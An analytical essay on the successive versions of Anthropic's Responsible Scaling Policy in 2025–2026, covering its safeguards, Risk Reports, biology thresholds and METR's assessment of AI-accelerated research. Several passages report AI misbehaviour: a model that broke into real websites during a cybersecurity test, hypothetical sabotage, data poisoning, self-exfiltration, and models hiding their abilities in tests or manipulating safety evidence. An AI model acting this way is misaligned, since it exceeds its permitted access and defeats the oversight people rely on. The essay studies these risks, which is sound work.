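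The first version also set a timetable for testing, based on "effective compute", a measure of training that combines computing power with improvements in method. Anthropic had to retest a model whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold, or after three months of other improvements. The tests needed a sixfold buffer, so a model had to fail them by the time it reached a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that narrowly passed could therefore grow fourfold before its next test without becoming dangerous.

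Version 2.0 kept the duty to pause but dropped much of this detail. Anthropic said it removed the sixfold figure because nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. Instead, the company would have to make a case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold. It extended the testing interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to put frequency ahead of quality. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggered ASL-3 automatically, and became a checkpoint that prompts further tests. From then on, "ASL" referred only to a set of safeguards.

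Anthropic had reasonable grounds for each change, but together the changes made the policy harder for outsiders to enforce. Anyone with the test records could check whether Anthropic had left a sixfold buffer, whereas deciding whether a model is "sufficiently far" from danger requires judgement, and Anthropic was making that judgement about its own model.

With version 2.0, Anthropic also admitted that it had not fully complied with version 1.0. It named four lapses:

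- It finished its latest round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

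Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the last two lapses are more serious because they affect whether a test can detect a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic began tracking the gaps in its prompting, and it changed the rule for the late tests and the missing buffer. One of its two lessons from the year was that the policy needed more flexibility.

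### The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 because of its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Seven months earlier, it had published its plans for the safeguards, which had four layers of protection against misuse.

The first layer was access controls, which would give ordinary users the standard safeguards but allow adjustments for partners who passed a background check and needed them for work such as safety testing. In the second layer, classifiers, separate AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, would read each request and each answer as the model produced it, and block the dangerous ones. A slower system would examine conversations afterwards, using a model that needs little computing power to scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model. Finally, staff would respond quickly to new "jailbreaks",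 the tricks people use to get round a model's refusals, by retraining the classifiers against them.

To protect its model weights, Anthropic planned to require several people to approve access and to grant it only temporarily. It would also allow only approved software on staff computers and plant fake weights to expose intruders.

On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Until then, Anthropic had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by jailbreaking it than from one of the few employees able to steal it. This reasoning is plausible for novice attackers, but Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before first having to meet it, so it is hard to tell whether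 the threat analysis or the deadline drove the change.

Anthropic activated the safeguards on 22 May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but it could not make a strong case that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, but said that the results were still ambiguous and that more powerful models arrive before such studies finish.

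*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a trial published the same month, illustrates the problem. It randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to use either AI models or only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled the work of building a virus from genetic material. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The best estimate was that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made people worse.

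The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. It is weak evidence about smaller effects because so few people in either group finished. Even if ten people with AI and only five without it had completed the core tasks, the difference would not have been statistically significant. If those models were below the threshold, Anthropic put the safeguards in place early. That mistake would have been fairly inexpensive, since the company says it could run ASL-3 at reasonable cost.

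The larger failure was that the safeguards did not cover the outside contractors Anthropic pays to rate its models' answers and try to break the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on any of the contractors' chats. A software flag intended for internal use had turned them off, along with the logging that would have revealed the problem. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, and many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even a low-skilled attacker. Anthropic concluded that a person planning an attack could probably have been hired.

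Anthropic then had a Claude model search every message these people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, but it now considers other undiscovered gaps more likely.

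Tests of the model before release could not have found this fault, because it lay in how Anthropic had connected the safeguards to its systems. A developer that relies on prevention therefore also has to keep checking after release that the safeguards are running.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. For each, it gives what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low.

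| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-novel chemical or biological weapons:** the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or stealing it |
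| **Novel chemical or biological weapons:** the model can replace scarce world-class experts for a well-funded team developing a weapon that could do as much damage as Covid-19 | Apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
| **Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings:** an AI system has enough access, autonomy and capacity for deception that it could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe | Describe the systems' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not commit such sabotage |
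| **Automated research:** AI could do the work of large, top-level research teams or dramatically accelerate it | Pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, and assess the models' behaviour | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models themselves, probably with security near SL4 |

Anthropic expects to meet its own industry recommendations for non-novel weapons and misaligned systems, but does not guarantee that it will. It makes no such prediction for novel weapons, where it could deploy a model with ASL-3-strength protections while recommending security near SL4 for the whole industry. The policy does not require Anthropic to pause until it meets the recommended standard, but Anthropic must discuss in its Risk Reports whether it is meeting that standard.

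The recommendations no longer specify future safeguards as the old ASLs did. Anthropic found such lists too rigid and now asks for a "strong argument", much like a safety case. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about which arguments count as strong. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. Until someone takes on that role, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, judge Anthropic's own case.

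### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic must keep a public list, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, of goals for improving its safeguards. The company grades its own progress toward these goals and may change them, but it says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it. The roadmap is meant to create internal pressure to do safety work that competes with commercial priorities.

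Anthropic has met several of the goals. By April 2026 it had launched its "moonshot" security research projects and finished a study of how different data-retention rules could improve its safeguards. Anthropic also runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and it aimed to build an internal method that matched their combined efforts. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed this in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target, with an automated system that it compared with bounties run between April and September.

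The bug bounty may be too easy a standard. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, observes that the UK's AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. A system that outperforms the bounty could therefore still miss jailbreaks that a skilled government team would find.

### Risk Reports

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover all its publicly deployed models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those already covered. If Anthropic finds that it has deployed such a model internally between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Covering internal models partly addresses a gap that METR pointed out in 2023, which is that a model can be dangerous before its release. The August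 2026 report covers an internal system called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than the strongest model Anthropic had released at the time. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and had not run the full set of pre-release tests on it.

A report must describe the threats, test results and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic's case for proceeding depends partly on marginal risk, the company must also compare itself with its competitors and say what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. When marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints some of the directors, must also approve.

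Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 shows what such an argument looks like. Its section on misalignment considers dangers such as a model sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models or copying itself out of the company's control. It divides the risk into three parts: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each part, the expected harm is the probability that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. The report argues that at least one of these factors is small for each part. One of its central claims is that current models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving covertly.

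Mowshowitz accepts the arithmetic but doubts several of the inputs. The evidence that models are bad at concealment comes from tests, and a model that was good at concealment might hide its skill in a test. The report also says safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from broad, undetected misalignment. Mowshowitz replies that if Anthropic had failed to detect the problem, it would probably have failed to contain it too, and cites a recent example of poor detection. In 141,006 runs of a cybersecurity test, a model had unintended access to the internet, and in three incidents it broke into real websites. Anthropic noticed only after similar events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

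Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating for this risk, but because of the break-ins it raised the rating to "low" to allow for uncertainty. Senior staff disagreed about the change, according to The Next Web. That detail comes from an appendix to the argument, for which Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages and documents and asked it to check the draft for omissions. Claude wrote that the section was largely faithful to the record, but that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report without fully addressing them.

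Risk Reports have given outsiders more information. The account of the contractor gap comes from one of them. In the same report, Anthropic corrected its February report, which had not considered the contractors' platforms, and raised its assessment of the earlier biological risk from very low to low. Mowshowitz, who had expected little from Risk Reports, now writes that he was wrong.

Outside review is less developed. The policy requires it only when a report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the automated-research threshold) and Anthropic has redacted the report so heavily that readers could not properly assess its conclusions. The trust can also request a review, but had not done so for the August report. Under the formal procedure, reviewers see nearly everything and may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information.

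METR's reviews so far show the value of outside scrutiny and the limits of the early arrangements. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February edition, concluded that the section did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's review of the August edition, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It did neither, and the reviewers kept their conclusions, but readers must trust that Anthropic would also have allowed a harsher review. METR expects different terms in future because Anthropic has begun giving some evaluators access similar to an employee's.

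### Commitments that depend on competitors

The old duty to pause survives in part in Appendix A of the policy, which sets out three situations.

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
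- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will match or exceed their overall safety, and will delay as needed until it does.
- A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

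The first two commitments cover a race with one clear leader and a race in which everyone is careful. They leave out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it fears. If Anthropic cannot tell how safe a rival's unreleased model is, the second commitment also does not apply, because it requires strong evidence. Anthropic had little occasion to apply either commitment to delay before November 2026, when it said in a securities filing that it had met its automated-research threshold.

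The policy does say that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. That leaves the company free to pause without obliging it to.

### Where the newest Claude models stand on biology

Anthropic calls its threshold for non-novel weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel weapons CB-2. When it launched Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but said this was much less clear than before.

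Two weeks before that launch, version 3.3 changed the definition of CB-2 from AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers develop novel weapons to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The August Risk Report states that Anthropic's models may give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new definition, according to The Next Web. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have found it very hard to say its models were below the threshold.

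Anthropic said the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind, which was that an AI system might replace a handful of specialists. Whether a system helps is a weak test, since a good search engine also helps a research team. Mowshowitz agrees that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about ignoring all the others. He also objects to relaxing rules shortly before a release, because people in a hurry to launch will find reasons why a threshold should not count. In his view, a developer should sometimes honour a threshold it has come to think mistaken, even when doing so puts it at a real disadvantage.

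The change may have had little practical effect. Under version 3.4, crossing CB-2 would extend ASL-3-strength protection to more uses and lead Anthropic to advise policymakers, and Mowshowitz describes the biology classifiers on the newer models as already draconian. The change did more damage to Anthropic's credibility, because outsiders learn less from hearing that a model did not cross a threshold if Anthropic can revise the threshold just before the model might cross it.

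Later models have had the same result. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 and expressed some uncertainty about its judgement. An outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2. But it found that the conclusion relied too heavily on the subjective views of a few experts, and that one automated test might not have drawn out the model's full ability. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that the newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

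### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic gave three reasons for dropping the general duty to pause. Its tests had not produced evidence clear enough to persuade other companies or governments to act. The political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. And the higher safety levels might require protections that no company could build alone, such as RAND's SL5. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

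The policy itself adds the collective-action argument that what matters to the public is the total risk from all developers. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence public policy.

This argument depends on how much Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces the risk from its rivals. Suppose, hypothetically, that Anthropic's models add a yearly 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, and each of four less careful rivals adds 1 in 100. A pause by Anthropic would remove 1 in 1,000 from the total. If Anthropic's presence, through its research and example, makes each rival 5% less dangerous, it removes 2 in 1,000, so continuing is safer for the world. If it makes each rival only 1% less dangerous, it removes 0.4 in 1,000,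 and pausing is safer. The two options are equally safe at 2.5%.

Nobody has measured that influence, and it could be negative. The August Risk Report includes a section on how Anthropic speeds up the field. As Mowshowitz summarises it, other developers train their models on Claude's answers, use Claude in their own research, pick up Anthropic's ideas and attract investment because Anthropic has shown what is possible. Each of these effects weakens the case for continuing.

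Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes the influence is positive and large. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives recruitment as an example. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But most of the influence Anthropic claims for the RSP itself dates from the period when the duty to pause was in force. In its announcement of version 3.0, the company credits the old policy with pushing it to build better classifiers and encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. It is uncertain whether a policy of public goals and reports can exert the same pressure.

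Critics also objected that Anthropic had gone back on its word. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) supports that reading, since its first sentence describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI likewise describes the original policy as a commitment to pause.

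Holden Karnofsky, whose Carnegie Endowment paper had set out the if-then approach, defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

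Both accounts of the old text are accurate. It contained a firm rule and a warning that the rule could change, and a careful reader should have given weight to both. The timing supports the critics, though, because Anthropic gave up the rule before it had forced the company to stop. Anthropic did so because it expected a situation in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones go ahead, which the new policy says "has not yet arisen".

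Anthropic could answer that changing the rule early was more honest than waiting until it had a model it wanted to release. If it had kept a rule it did not expect to follow, outsiders would have relied on a protection that did not exist. That is a good reason to announce the change openly, as Anthropic did, but a weaker one for dropping the general duty to pause at every level. Anthropic had met ASL-3 without much difficulty and could have kept a firm rule for the safeguards it already knew how to build.

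### Holding back without a rule

Since the rewrite, Anthropic has delayed models that its policy did not clearly require it to delay. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the release of its latest model and limited employees' use of it. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought the model would be more likely, without better safeguards, to help malicious users or take unauthorised actions such as hacking. The company had found that its misuse classifiers did not meet the standard it wanted for more capable models. It gave its researchers six more weeks and said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

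None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 is specifically about hacking, which Mowshowitz had criticised in August. Anthropic therefore acted on a danger for which its framework prescribes no safeguards, as defenders of the framework would hope a flexible policy allows. Mowshowitz had also predicted this, writing that leading developers would probably treat an obviously risky model as though it had crossed a threshold, and adjust any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crossed. Safety then depends on the good sense of whoever is in charge and on how much commercial pressure they are under.

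In the essay, Amodei argues that AI developers need to slow down, though he still considers a halt to development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He favours legislation that would block developers from training and deploying new models until they have matching safeguards, and suggests giving CAISSI the power to decide when a pause is warranted. These measures would restore something close to the condition in version 1.0, but they would apply to every developer under US law, and a government agency would make the decision.

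## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the automated-research threshold in its policy. The threshold is meant to identify AI systems that speed up the development of their successors. Anthropic worries that such systems could bring about the other dangers it tests for, including help with weapons, before anyone has safeguards ready. The company had reworded the threshold twice that year. For months, neither its own researchers nor outside evaluators could say with confidence whether Anthropic had crossed it.

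### Replacement or acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, gives two routes to the threshold. One is replacement, which means that Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at up to five times the cost. The other is acceleration, which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
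- Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of training grows 9-fold. Two such years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the yearly gain to 18-fold would make progress only about 32% faster than normal.

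### Why doubled productivity is not doubled progress

Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the inputs to research need not double its output. The gap can be large, as its own example shows. AI assistants do not give researchers more chips, so if computing power still grows threefold in the year, algorithms have to make three normal years of progress in that year, a 27-fold improvement (3 × 3 × 3), for the total to reach 81-fold.

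Finding better algorithms also takes experiments, which need computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. (Cotra works at METR but wrote this as a personal view.) In this model, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work nine times as fast to triple it. If they worked twice as fast, algorithms would improve 41% faster and overall progress would be 21% faster, a 14-fold yearly gain instead of 9-fold.

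Cotra adds that faster research uses up easy ideas sooner. She suggests that Anthropic's researchers might by now need a tenfold speed-up to keep overall progress at double the old rate. These figures depend heavily on how progress is modelled. If labour counted for 70% and experiments for 30%, the ninefold requirement would fall to about fivefold.

Figures on the output of Anthropic's engineers therefore don't settle whether it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that it still implies each researcher's output more than doubled, though not all of Kwa's colleagues agree. Output per researcher could have doubled well before Anthropic's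 models began to improve twice as fast.

### The rewordings of April and July 2026

| Version | What counted as crossing | Normal pace for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (February) | A model could compress two years of AI progress into one | AI progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1 (April) | Models could replace all research staff, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and the trend "could lead" to more acceleration | The pace expected without significant AI help |
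| 3.4 (July) | The same, except that more acceleration must seem "likely" | The pace expected without significant AI help, and also the fastest extended pace seen without it |

The April update to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.1, based the threshold for automated AI research on how fast the company's models were improving as a series, rather than on what a single model could do, as in the February edition. Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications but acknowledged that some changed the substance of this threshold.

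The July change addressed a case raised in discussion. Suppose Anthropic's models once improved by 10 points a year on some index, and the pace would by now have fallen to 5 without AI, but AI keeps it at 10. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, which would probably have met the threshold under the April wording. It would not meet the threshold under the July wording because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that progress may not accelerate if other factors keep slowing research down, and the threshold is meant to catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster rate.

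That is a good reason if the only danger is runaway speed. But AI already accounts for half of all progress in this example, and people could lose track of how AI systems build their successors even if the pace stayed constant.

### The August Risk Report

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered its models as of 15 July, one week after the new wording took effect. In the public version, Anthropic judged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. It rated the risk from automated research as low. According to a news story on Webull, a brokerage site, Anthropic also said it was less confident in this judgement than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. A saturated test can no longer measure improvement because models already solve nearly all of it.

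Anthropic's private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

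In May, METR (2026) had already objected that the previous report, from February, relied on a staff survey too small and too coarsely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could fully automate it.

On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed" the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. METR's main complaint about the figure was that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

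That complaint is fair. Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and a reader of the public report would not have known how close the estimate was. The delay also matters, because almost four months passed between the date the report covered and METR's review. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about eight months.

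### METR's own estimate

On the same day, METR published a study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models.

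To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. It plotted each model's score against time, dating each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. It then compared the slope after October 2025 with the slope from March 2024 to October 2025.

The later slope was 1.9 times as steep as the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions varies, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because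 Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other developers do.

Including unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more likely. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Someone watching only public releases could therefore reasonably have argued that nothing unusual was happening.

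Based on the index and the other evidence they had seen, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks whose results are easy to check. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It remains unclear how well this speedup carries over to open-ended research, such as deciding which questions are worth an experiment.

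METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought other factors unrelated to AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. This was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

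The 80% figure affects whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would still be 1.2 times as fast as before, so the actual pace is only about 1.7 times the pace without AI. To double the pace without AI, Anthropic would have to progress 2.4 times as fast as before. Cotra compares the current pace with the fastest pace before AI contributed much, and concludes from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Version 3.4 requires the current pace to be double both that earlier pace and the pace without AI, and the published evidence does not clearly establish either.

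Outsiders have little chance of settling this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because the evidence could help other developers go faster. This included forecasts for future models. METR could state its main conclusions and say where redactions affected them, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement far more than they should. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

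Anthropic's reason for not publishing the details has some merit. If its methods do double the pace of progress, publishing them could speed up the whole industry and increase the danger. That is a weaker reason for withholding the details from a regulator or from several independent reviewers bound to confidentiality. According to Brinsa, METR recorded the company's rationale without endorsing it.

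### The filing of 10 November

Anthropic revised its account of the threshold twice in fifteen days, and Zinner compares the three versions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which may explain the revisions. In the United States, such a sale requires a prospectus called an S-1, and companies face legal liability for misleading investors in it.

On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

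A day earlier, in the system card (the safety and testing document) for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. The two statements are compatible because the system card assesses one model, while the acceleration route depends on the pace of progress across models, including progress that Anthropic expects. A company could meet the threshold by the acceleration route before any single model could do a researcher's whole job.

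There is a good argument for counting expectations toward the threshold. Test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is over, so waiting for clear proof would always mean acting late. But a threshold that relies on forecasts is only as trustworthy as the forecasts, which Anthropic has kept private. According to Zinner, the filing does not specify which models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

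Measurement is also likely to get harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used METR's tests of public models and reached the same conclusion about measurement as Anthropic had in August.

### What the crossing required

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to pause. The company's plan for this stage started with security research and record-keeping. AI systems would search the records for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI, and training data that conflicts with the principles Anthropic publishes for its models. Anthropic also planned to assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings, and to test whether its assessment methods could be fooled.

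These measures address a risk that Anthropic described to investors. Zinner quotes its warning that as Claude does more of the company's work, Anthropic "may lose visibility" into parts of that work, until no person or group can easily understand or control them.

Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It says developers at this stage should be able to make a strong case that no malicious insider with full access, not even the chief executive, could use the models to help cause a catastrophe. They should also consider that AI systems may have manipulated the evidence for that case, since those systems may by then be doing much of the analysis.

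Crossing the threshold could trigger two firmer duties, but the policy ties both to a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses it. One is outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report that covers such a model. Anthropic must publish its next report by February 2027. If the company decides that it is progressing fast enough but no deployed model qualifies, it could argue that this duty does not yet apply. That would be a poor reading of the policy, because the policy's plan for this threshold calls for outside review without that condition.

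The other duty is to delay development if Anthropic has a clear lead. It applies once Anthropic is about to develop a highly capable model, so a forecast can be enough to meet that condition, but there must also be clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, notes that Google rates Gemini 4 Argon below its own research-automation levels. Those levels differ from Anthropic's threshold, and a released model is little evidence of what a rival will build next.

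In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The six-week delay that Amodei announced on 30 November came after the threshold was crossed, but the reasons given were misuse and unauthorised actions such as hacking.

### Reactions

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against risks from advanced AI, published a statement from public figures condemning Anthropic for what it called a reckless race to recursive self-improvement. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that the institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, objected to the race to build AI that can build itself. They therefore opposed the work itself, however carefully Anthropic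 measures its progress.

Anthropic's own prospectus supports part of that complaint. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the original filing as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not build such AI, and will slow down only if the whole industry does. If so, the company is trying to build the capability its threshold is meant to warn about, and its executives have a commercial reason to welcome crossing it. Anthropic defends its position with the collective-action argument it gave for version 3.0.

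Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing METR's investigation and suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considered METR's central finding significant despite its limits, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

### Whether rewording sharpened the test or moved it

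The July wording is clearer about what Anthropic wants to detect, but it also made the acceleration route harder to satisfy by adding a comparison and by requiring that further acceleration seem likely, not just possible. Anything that meets the July test would also meet the April test. Anthropic made this change a week before it assessed its July models, with its estimate close to 2. Anthropic has not published anything that shows whether those models would have crossed the threshold under the April wording.

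One of Anthropic's changes in April, however, was inconvenient for the company because it let expected progress count toward the threshold as well as observed progress. Mowshowitz had expected developers to adjust inconvenient thresholds, but this time Anthropic relied on the new provision to declare in November that it had crossed the threshold. The declaration brought no automatic pause, though, and a company would be under much more pressure to reword a threshold that required it to stop work.

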